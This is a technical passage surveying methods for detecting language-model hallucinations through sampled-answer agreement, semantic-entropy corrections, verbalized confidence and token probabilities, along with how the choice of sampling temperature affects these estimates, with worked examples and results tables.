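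A single similarity score for a whole biography gives little information about which of its sentences are wrong. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) instead compare each sentence of a response with other responses to the same prompt. They generate the main response at temperature 0 and 20 others at temperature 1.

The most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT asks a language model whether each of 20 sampled answers supports the sentence being checked. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. With 5 yeses, 14 noes and one unclear reply, a sentence scores 14.5/20, or about 0.73. Another version, which needs less compute, uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, then averages these probabilities. A third finds the most similar sentence in each sample using BERTScore, which compares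 embeddings of individual words, and subtracts the average similarity from 1.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and checked all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were fully accurate. They measured how well each score found the inaccurate sentences by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that are flagged. They also averaged the scores over each passage and correlated the averages with the human ratings:

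| Comparison | Area for inaccurate sentences | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0% | 0.58 |
| Entailment model | 92.5% | 0.74 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4% | 0.78 |

The last three rows use the same samples, so the differences between them come entirely from the method of comparison. In a further test, the researchers replaced the samples with better evidence, the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the language model, but only from 0.58 to 0.59 for BERTScore.

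Asking whether the samples support a sentence also penalises true details that the samples leave out. If only 5 of 20 biographies mention a person's first job, a correct sentence about it will score about 0.75, because the other 15 don't support it. Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies avoids some of this penalty by asking the model directly about each claim.

### Contradictions that look similar

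Scores based on embeddings handle negation poorly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and a close paraphrase. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original sentence, and the ninth rated the two equally. The e5-large-v2 model, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for text, gave similarities of 0.96 for the negation and 0.93 for the paraphrase.

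This example is worse than average. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the embedding models put the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time.

An error of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose five of ten answers make a claim in identical words, the other five negate it in identical words, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.96. The degree score is then 0.02. Ten paraphrases of a single claim, with a similarity of 0.93 between every pair, score 0.06. The contradictory answers therefore score as more certain than the paraphrases, and directional concentration would give the same ranking.

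In a long sentence, changing a single word can have even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embedding errors are most harmful when a program turns the similarities back into clusters. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped answers whose embeddings were more similar than a set threshold. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in one cluster, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. The highest figure was for summaries of financial texts containing easily confused names.

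On those financial summaries, semantic entropy from GPT-5.4's answers had an AUROC of 0.49. Von Neumann entropy, computed from the same similarities without a threshold, had an AUROC of 0.75, so the small differences between the embeddings evidently helped predict errors. But the gain was only 0.03 on questions about finance and law, and zero on long questions about regulatory filings. With GPT-4.1-mini, von Neumann entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 on the financial summaries, slightly below chance.

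### Long answers that differ only in wording

Word overlap produces the opposite error when answers express the same fact in different words. Suppose ten answers state the same fact, each using 20 distinct words, and any two answers share ten of those words. Each pair has a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, and the degree score is 0.60. Ten one-word answers split evenly between Paris and Lyon score only 0.50, although they disagree about the fact. Entailment models can produce the same error, since they often give low scores when a short answer and a long answer agree.

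Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found that word overlap worked best on summaries. With their formula, the prediction–rejection ratio was 0.64 for ROUGE-L, 0.57 for entailment and 0.56 for embeddings. But they judged the summaries by textual similarity to a reference, not by factual accuracy. A summary with unusual wording could therefore get both a high uncertainty score and a low quality score without containing an error.

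## How many samples are needed and what other signals add

The scores in the last two sections describe only the sampled answers. A meaning with probability 0.1 is missing from five samples 59% of the time (0.9^5) and from ten samples 35% of the time. It takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Small samples therefore tend to understate entropy. Take the question about the French painter's birthplace, and suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.6 for Paris, 0.3 for Lyon and 0.1 for Marseille, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. This is the average discrete semantic entropy over all the samples that the model could produce:

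| Answers drawn | Average score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 |

The shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2N) for K possible meanings and N samples, so it is larger for questions with more possible answers and can change how questions rank. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of clusters in the sample as K. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, it raises the score from 0.90 to 1.00, but it adds nothing when all the answers agree. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies the correction to multiple-choice questions, where answers with the same letter form a cluster.

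### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

Ecologists have the same problem when a sample of insects leaves out rare species. The missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from the sample. The classic Good–Turing estimate of it is

M = Φ_1 / N

where Φ_1 is the number of clusters that contain a single answer. In the birthplace example only Marseille appears once, so M is 0.1.

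The Chao–Shen estimator uses M to correct the entropy. It first scales down the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings, so that q_k = (1 − M) n_k / N. It then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

H = −sum_k [q_k ln q_k / (1 − (1 − q_k)^N)]

The division gives extra weight to rare meanings to account for similar ones that weren't sampled. The score for clusters of 6, 3 and 1 rises from 0.90 to 1.06. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the uncorrected score was already right and the corrected one is too high. Such corrections reduce the typical error over many samples, but they can make a single estimate worse.

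Good–Turing also fails at the extremes. If all ten answers differ, the estimated missing mass is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. If no answer appears exactly once, the estimated missing mass is zero.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing mass differently. A meaning with probability q is absent from N samples with probability (1 − q)^N, so the expected missing mass is the sum of q(1 − q)^N over all meanings, seen and unseen. Their method looks for a value m that reproduces itself in this sum:

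m = sum_k q_k (1 − q_k)^N + m(1 − m/v)^N, with q_k = (1 − m) n_k / N

The first part covers the observed meanings. The second assumes that v unseen meanings share the missing mass equally. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the total number of meanings from the cluster sizes and subtract the number observed. The result is v, which the program keeps between 1 and an upper limit that depends on N.
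2. Start with a guess of 0.5 for m.
3. Calculate the right-hand side and adjust m until the two sides match.
4. Use m in place of M in the Chao–Shen formula.

With clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers and one unseen meaning, m is 0.081 and the entropy is 1.05. If all the answers fall into one cluster, both are zero.

McCabe and Huang first tested SENECA on 72 known distributions, drawing ten samples at a time. When the possible labels were equally likely and outnumbered the samples, SENECA's typical error was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 1.39 for the uncorrected formula. With ten labels or fewer, the errors were 0.25 for SENECA, 0.26 for Chao–Shen and 0.33 for the uncorrected formula. SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families of distributions when labels outnumbered samples.

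The benefit was much smaller when the estimates were used to find wrong answers. The tests covered five language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and six question-answering datasets, with ten answers per question. SENECA and four older corrections all had a higher average AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy, but the five corrections' averages differed by less than 0.001.

A more accurate entropy estimate may rank the questions in almost the same order, and so leave the AUROC almost unchanged. SENECA in its basic form uses only cluster sizes, so two questions with the same cluster sizes always get the same score, and every question with ten matching answers still scores zero.

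A variant called SENECA-U did better by estimating the number of meanings with the eigenvalue sum from the previous section, which accounts for how similar the answers are. It came third in average AUROC, behind the eigenvalue sum and the "hybrid" entropy that McCabe and colleagues proposed in 2025. The hybrid method estimates the number of meanings from both single-answer clusters and the eigenvalue sum, then uses the larger estimate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* credits that correction with removing the downward bias, although McCabe and Huang note that no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

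### Getting more from fewer answers

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They start with a belief about how the model's probability might be spread over the possible meanings, and each answer updates it. The starting belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for an unknown set of probabilities. With K possible meanings and c_j answers for meaning j, the expected entropy is

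E[H] = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − sum_j [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and α sets the weight of the starting belief. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.78 nats after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten. Discrete semantic entropy is zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are stronger evidence than two.

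The number of distinct meanings among the model's possible answers, K, is unknown in advance, so the method estimates its typical values from 200 training questions and averages over the possibilities. It also uses the probability of each sampled text. If the model gave the answer "Paris" with probability 0.95, all other meanings together can have a probability of at most 0.05. Using these probabilities lets the method produce a useful estimate from a single answer.

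Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, with 800 test questions for each combination. With two answers per question, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five answers, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. The gap is larger with two answers because discrete entropy can then be only 0 or 0.69, which leaves many questions tied, and the text probabilities help to separate them.

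An adaptive version keeps drawing answers until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' estimators to reach the same AUROC. The method requires token probabilities and many samples for each training question, but no answers marked right or wrong.

*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) sets the number of samples before generating any. A probe, which is a small trained model, uses the language model's internal representation of the question to predict the entropy of its answers. Questions with low predicted entropy get one reasoning path, and those with the highest get the maximum number. This saves computation when picking an answer by majority vote. It is less suitable for detecting errors, because a single answer provides no disagreement to measure, and questions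 that the model gets confidently wrong would tend to receive only one. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* describes a related probe that estimates semantic entropy from one run, which avoids the five- to tenfold increase in computation from sampling. Both probes need access to the model's internal state.

### Other signals of uncertainty

Disagreement is only one of the signals that a model's output provides. The others differ in what they measure and in what access they require:

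| Signal | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | How much several answers differ | Text of the answers |
| Sequence likelihood | The probability of the exact text of one answer | Log-probabilities of the chosen tokens |
| Token entropy | How spread out the next-token probabilities are, averaged over an answer | Log-probabilities of the alternatives at each step |
| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model judges a proposed answer | Log-probability of that one token |
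| Verbalized confidence | The number or words a model gives when asked how sure it is | Text only |

Sequence likelihood and token entropy come from answers the system has already generated, so they need no extra runs. Like entropy over word strings, sequence likelihood mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, and length normalisation doesn't fix this.

The computed token entropy depends on how many alternatives the provider returns. At T = 1, the three-token vocabulary from the first section has an entropy of 0.83 nats. If the provider returns only the top two tokens and the program rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the entropy is 0.58 nats. If the provider returns only the top token, the rescaled entropy is always zero.

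P(True) requires a second, usually short, call to the model. Showing the model its sampled answers first, as Farquhar and colleagues did, also requires generating those samples. How useful P(True) is depends heavily on the model. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was below 0.5 on all four datasets for the older Llama 2 7B, but between 0.65 and 0.84 for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters.

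Verbalized confidence can be requested in the original prompt, so it is available after a single run, unlike agreement among samples. It works even with services that return only text. However, the stated confidence depends on how it is requested.

### Two signals in reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested how verbalized confidence and agreement improve with more samples in models that write out long reasoning before answering. They ran three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and other technical subjects, and the humanities. They collected ten runs per question at each developer's recommended settings, with a temperature of 1 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the other two, then repeatedly drew subsets of two, five and eight runs to estimate the AUROC at each size.

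The scored answer was the majority answer, â, with ties broken at random. Self-consistency is the share of runs that gave it:

SC = (number of runs answering â) / K

where K is now the number of runs. Verbalized confidence, VC, is the average confidence stated in those runs, rescaled from 0 to 1. The combined score is the plain average of the two:

SCVC = 0.5 × SC + 0.5 × VC

If two runs both answer A with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, SC is 1, VC is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. These are the average AUROCs:

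| Tasks | Score | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Self-consistency | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Verbalized confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and technical subjects | Self-consistency | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Verbalized confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
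| Humanities | Self-consistency | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Verbalized confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two runs beats either signal alone with eight runs in all three groups and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions are law, the science questions in GPQA and the competition problems from AIME, where the differences are small.

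AIME is also where self-consistency most clearly outperforms verbalized confidence as a single signal. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.826 with two runs and 0.900 with eight, compared with 0.672 and 0.817 for verbalized confidence. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 60 problems, and self-consistency was stronger for only two of the three models. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, verbalized confidence was slightly better with two runs and clearly better with eight.

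Del and colleagues conclude that self-consistency lags behind verbalized confidence with up to eight runs, which holds for their group averages but not for every task. Self-consistency was ahead in law at every number of runs, and narrowly ahead in physics and engineering with eight runs.

The large gain in mathematics may be partly due to a weak prompt for verbalized confidence. The main experiment used a prompt that told the model to reflect on its certainty. In a separate comparison, that prompt had an AUROC of 0.694 in mathematics, while one that simply asked for a confidence score had 0.732. A better prompt would probably narrow the gap between verbalized confidence and the combined score, but this difference of about 0.04 is much smaller than the gain from combining.

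Fifteen of the 17 tasks are multiple choice, so the program can compare letters exactly, without the clustering mistakes that affect free text. But wrong answers are more likely to match by chance when there are only a few options. The results support using both signals on questions with short, easily compared answers, but don't show how much the combination would help when answers are sentences or paragraphs.

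### Why a second signal helps

With two runs, self-consistency is either 1 or 0.5. Many pairs of right and wrong answers therefore have the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Suppose the two runs agree on 80% of the questions a model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong:

- In 48% of pairs, the runs agree on the right answer and disagree on the wrong one, so the order is correct.
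- In 8% of pairs, the order is reversed.
- In the other 44%, the two answers have the same score.

The AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2, or 0.70. If verbalized confidence puts 75% of the tied pairs in the right order, the AUROC rises to 0.48 + 0.75 × 0.44, or 0.81. If it orders them no better than chance, the AUROC stays at 0.70. A second signal is useful when it helps separate questions that the first can't.

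With two runs, the averaging formula works almost exactly like this. A question on which the runs agree ranks as more certain than one on which they disagree, unless the stated confidence on the second question is at least 50 percentage points higher. This helps explain why Del and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference as long as both signals had some influence.

The benefit of combining signals depends on how much they differ. Del and colleagues found that the rank correlation between self-consistency and verbalized confidence was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them helped most.

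### Token evidence when all the answers agree

Unanimous wrong answers are the hardest case for semantic entropy because it gives them all a score of zero. Pawar and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether token probabilities could separate right from wrong answers when all the sampled answers agree. They used four models and seven datasets, usually sampling ten answers per question, and compared several ways of combining the evidence.

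Their TopK score (unrelated to top-k sampling) uses only token probabilities:

TopK = mean_i(H_i) + variance_i(ℓ_i)

H_i is the average token entropy of answer i, and ℓ_i is its average log-probability per token. The score is high if the model spread its probability over many possible tokens, or if it gave some answers a much higher probability per token than others.

CoCoA, a method from an earlier paper, multiplies the negative log-probability of the scored answer by the average dissimilarity between that answer and the samples. An answer with probability 0.5 and an average dissimilarity of 0.2 scores 0.69 × 0.2, or 0.14. Because the score is a product, it is close to zero when all the answers are nearly identical, even if the model assigned low probabilities to the answer's tokens.

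The other two methods learn from answers already marked right or wrong. "Gated" uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and a classifier based on token probabilities when there is only one. "Stacked" gives a single classifier both kinds of evidence for every question. Gated ranks entropies and classifier probabilities on one scale, which is awkward because a nine-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.33 nats, would rank as more certain than a unanimous set to which the classifier gave a 50% chance of error.

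Here are some of the AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
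| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Long questions on regulatory filings | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Token probabilities helped most with precise details. On one finance question, the right answer was 15 December 2022, and the model answered 15 December 2021. A misread digit on a cheque also barely changes the meaning of an answer, but the model may have assigned that digit a low probability.

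When all the answers formed one cluster, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in these cases scored below the median for right ones. Neither signal works well when a model repeats the same mistake with high confidence in every token.

A version of Stacked was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. Stacked needs answers from the same kind of task that are already labelled as correct or incorrect, and it can pick up patterns that have little to do with knowledge. On SQuAD, for example, its strongest predictor was answer length. On AmbigQA, it did worse than semantic entropy alone, and CoCoA did best for all four models.

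The exact rankings are unreliable. Most datasets had 200 questions or fewer, and the set of long questions had only 30. On every dataset, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. When Pawar and colleagues generated a new set of answers with GPT-4.1-mini, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31. The semantic entropy baseline was also weak because it clustered answers by their embeddings.

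Another limit was that GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy part of TopK was always zero. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

Sampling more answers didn't reliably help. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 per question, and 10 gave the highest average AUROC across the six text datasets, though the best number varied by dataset.

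### The cost of long reasoning

A second sample of a one-word answer takes very little compute, but a second run of a reasoning model generates another full chain of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run. If a typical run took 20,000, two runs would use 40,000 tokens per question and eight would use 160,000.

Using two runs with the combined score instead of one run with verbalized confidence doubles the compute and raises the AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics, 0.064 in science and technical subjects, and 0.064 in the humanities. Increasing from two runs to eight quadruples the compute and raises the combined score's AUROC by only 0.042, 0.018 and 0.021, respectively. For most uses, two runs are the better choice. The extra six make more sense in mathematics, or when a system already needs several runs to choose an answer by majority vote.

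The model can also read its completed reasoning and rate its confidence in a second pass. The best version of this method had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, well below the 0.842 of the two-run combination, and the second pass can be long.

Measuring agreement also takes fewer tokens when the model's reasoning is shorter. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens. In mathematics, physics and psychology, self-consistency predicted correctness better at low effort, where those tokens allowed more runs. But if a system gives users the high-effort answer, low-effort runs measure the model's uncertainty when it reasons less, and it may fail on different questions at the two effort levels.

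## Choosing the temperature for an uncertainty estimate

Published studies differ on which sampling temperature gives the best uncertainty estimates. Even the group that introduced semantic entropy used 0.5 in 2023 and 1 in 2024.

If the temperature is too low, a model that is unsure still gives its most probable answer every time. If it is too high, the model makes random mistakes on questions it usually gets right, and these look like uncertainty.

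Suppose two questions each have two possible one-word answers. At T = 1, the model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 on an unfamiliar question and 0.95 to 0.05 on a familiar one. This is the chance that ten samples include both answers:

| Temperature | Unfamiliar question | Familiar question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 87% |

The two questions are easiest to tell apart at a temperature of 0.5. Entropy also accounts for how many samples give each answer, so it can often separate them at 1 as well, but at 2 they look much more alike.

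The best temperature depends on the model's probabilities. If the split on the unfamiliar question were 0.9 to 0.1, ten samples at temperature 0.5 would include both answers only 12% of the time, and a higher temperature would work better. Further training often concentrates a model's probability on one answer like this, so a temperature that suits a base model may be too low for a chatbot.

### Two sweeps with different results

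Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature in their 2023 tests of OPT, a base model. Semantic entropy and length-normalised string entropy both had their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5 on TriviaQA and CoQA. As the temperature rose, the sampled answers had fewer words in common but were also less often correct. On CoQA, string entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy at high temperatures, where the answers became too garbled to cluster reliably.

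Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, found a different pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Dataset | Score | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| | Degree | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.730 |
| | Verbalized confidence | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.578 |
| | Inv-Entropy | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.827 | 0.810 |
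| SciQ | Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| | Degree | 0.569 | 0.672 | 0.730 | 0.816 |
| | Verbalized confidence | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| | Inv-Entropy | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.795 |

SciQ is a set of science questions. The original SciQ table is captioned TriviaQA, but the paper's text and most of the matching figures elsewhere suggest the results are for SciQ. Inv-Entropy is the team's own method, which also rephrases the question.

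Semantic entropy improved with every increase in temperature on both datasets. Its weak results at 0.3 are probably due to ties. The prompt asked for a concise answer with only the name, and at a low temperature GPT-3.5 would usually give the same name each time. If the samples disagreed for 12% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, disagreement would be a good warning. But most pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be tied at zero entropy, and the AUROC would be only 0.55.

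Temperature also changes the measured gap between methods. Inv-Entropy's lead over semantic entropy shrinks from 0.291 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.078 at 1.4 on TriviaQA, and from 0.219 to 0.022 on SciQ. The paper's main comparison on TriviaQA repeats the older methods' results from temperature 0.3, where semantic entropy performs worst.

Kernel language entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.333 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.155 at 1.4, far below chance. It ranked answers backwards so reliably that an error in the test seems likely, and the score's sign may have been reversed. If so, correcting the sign would give an AUROC of 0.845 at 1.4, among the best in the test.

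The test may also have used fewer questions than reported. Song and colleagues state that they sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset, but many of their percentages are multiples of 1/98, and their error margins of about 0.05 would fit roughly 100 questions. Even with that few questions, the rise in semantic entropy's AUROC on SciQ is unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be.

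### The temperature of the scored answer

The two sweeps may also differ in how the scored answer was generated. Kuhn and colleagues generated it separately with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Song and colleagues don't state the temperature they used for their scored answer, but their Brier scores give some evidence about it.

Here the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is correct and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). If an uncertainty score carries no usable information about correctness, the best option is to give every answer a probability equal to the overall accuracy a, which yields a Brier score of a(1 − a).

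The researchers converted each uncertainty score into probabilities using a method that can't reverse the score's ranking. Kernel language entropy ranked the answers backwards, so its converted probabilities should be nearly the same for every answer. Its Brier score on TriviaQA rose from 0.188 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.218 at 1.4, which implies that accuracy fell from about 75% to 68%. The same calculation for SciQ implies that accuracy fell from about 68% to 63%.

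This suggests that the scored answer was generated at the same temperature as the samples, though a drop of this size could be chance in a small test. Such a design could favour high temperatures, because a random slip in the scored answer would count as an error, and the questions most prone to slips would also have the most disagreement among their samples.

How the scored answer is generated can't explain all of the difference between studies. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) always generated it at temperature 0.1, but the best sampling temperature still varied widely with the model and the task. For semantic entropy with the base model Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on the math problems in SVAMP. For the smaller, instruction-trained Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

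### Mixing several temperatures

Because the best temperature was so hard to predict, Cecere and colleagues, who work at Amazon, proposed using several for each question. Their method, Monte Carlo Temperature, has four steps:

1. Choose a lowest and highest temperature, here 0.1 and 1.0.
2. Pick one temperature for each sample from evenly spaced values in that range.
3. Generate one answer at each temperature.
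4. Calculate an ordinary uncertainty score from all the answers together.

With five samples, every question got the same temperatures (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0), because the method drew five values without replacement from a list of five. The set was therefore not random, despite the method's name.

The tests used Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SVAMP and BioASQ (a biomedical set), with 1,000 from each except SVAMP, which has fewer. Amazon's Nova Micro clustered the answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the scored ones. The researchers tested five uncertainty scores, but only two on Llama, because the service they used for it returned no token probabilities.

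They compared the mixture with three ways of choosing one fixed temperature. The first, called the oracle, was the temperature with the highest AUROC on the test questions themselves, which nobody could know in advance. The second was the temperature that did best on average across other models and datasets. The third was a random choice from the same five values.

Across 68 combinations of score, model and dataset, the mixture's AUROC was on average 3.77% below the oracle's. The shortfall was 5.34% for the best-on-average temperature and 5.85% for a random one. These are relative differences, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 counts as 5%. Averaging the published results separately for each score gives a more useful picture:

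| Score | Mixture | Best on average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Number of clusters | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 3.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Entropy over strings | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| P(True) | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Of the three practical options, mixing was the best for the four scores based on entropy or clusters and the worst for P(True), where a random fixed temperature beat it in 10 of 12 combinations. P(True) uses the samples differently, showing them to the model before it judges a proposed answer, but the paper doesn't explain why mixing them does harm.

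The temperature that worked best on average across other models and datasets transferred poorly, doing only slightly better than a random one. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B on SVAMP, this temperature gave an AUROC of 0.654, compared with 0.768 for the oracle and 0.781 for the mixture.

### Whether the mixture matches the best temperature

Cecere and colleagues also state that the mixture achieved "statistical parity" with the oracle for every score, model and dataset, but some of the gaps are too large for that to be convincing. For semantic entropy with Mistral on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.754 for the mixture and 0.824 for the oracle. Averaged over the four datasets, the mixture's shortfall for semantic entropy was 6.1% with Mistral, compared with 1.3% for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 1.7% for Falcon-40B.

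The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions. If parity means that two intervals overlap, it is a weak standard. Suppose a quarter of Mistral's 1,000 scored answers were wrong. A standard formula would then give intervals of about 0.716 to 0.791 for the mixture and 0.790 to 0.858 for the oracle, which barely overlap. But the gap of 0.070 between the two would be about 2.7 times its standard error, which most researchers would call a significant difference.

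The oracle also has an unfair advantage because picking the highest of several noisy results on the test set favours lucky ones, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 0.070. The mixture beat the oracle in 13 of the 68 combinations. The results support using a mixture with entropy scores without labelled data for tuning, but they don't show that it always matches a well-chosen temperature.

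### Fitting one temperature to labelled data

With labelled data, a developer can fit the temperature instead. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* does this by checking how much probability the model gives to each token of a known correct answer. For token y_t, the loss is

loss = −ln p(y_t | question, earlier tokens; T)

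The fitted temperature is the one with the lowest average loss. In the three-token example from the first section, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. If the correct token is A in 50% of cases, B in 30% and C in 20%, the average loss is 1.54 at T = 0.5, 1.11 at T = 1 and 1.03 at T = 2. The fitted temperature is close to 2 because the model's probabilities at T = 2 (0.51, 0.31 and 0.19) nearly match the true frequencies.

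The researchers also tried selective smoothing, a loss that works the same way when the model's top token is correct but rewards spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary when the top token is wrong. Neither loss involves sampling or clustering, so any improvement in confidence about meanings is indirect.

### Seven ways to measure confidence in a cluster

After sampling ten answers and clustering them, the researchers calculated confidence in each cluster in seven ways. The birthplace example shows how much these can differ, with the same length-normalised probabilities as before (0.8 for each Paris answer, 0.5 for Lyon and 0.3 for Marseille). Each method gives every cluster a score, then divides by the total:

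| Cluster's score | Confidence in Paris |
|---|---|
| Number of answers | 0.60 |
| Sum of the answers' probabilities | 0.73 |
| Average of the answers' probabilities | 0.50 |
| Product of the probabilities, times the cluster's share of answers ("Bayesian") | 0.70 |
| The Bayesian score raised to the power 1/α, with α = 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Sum of the probabilities, reduced according to the entropy within the cluster | 0.50 |
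| Product of the probabilities raised to the power α = 0.5, times the cluster's share ("Gibbs") | 0.66 |

The methods that multiply probabilities can penalize agreement, because every additional answer makes a cluster's product smaller. If all ten answers had a probability of 0.5, the Bayesian method would rank the single Marseille answer above the six Paris ones. This may help explain why the Bayesian and Gibbs methods picked less accurate answers on Natural Questions.

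### What fitting improved

The tests used instruction-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. For each dataset, the researchers fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions, chose the other settings on 2,000 and tested on another 2,000. They measured calibration as in ECE, but with the same number of answers in each bin. These are the results for Qwen, using only the number of answers in each cluster:

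| Dataset | Measure | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Calibration error | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| | AUROC of entropy | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | Calibration error | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| | AUROC of entropy | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Calibration error | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| | AUROC of entropy | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

Fitting greatly reduced the calibration error where it was high. On SQuAD, where the model has the source passage and is nearly always right, calibration error was already low, but fitting raised the AUROC by 0.114 over the better fixed setting.

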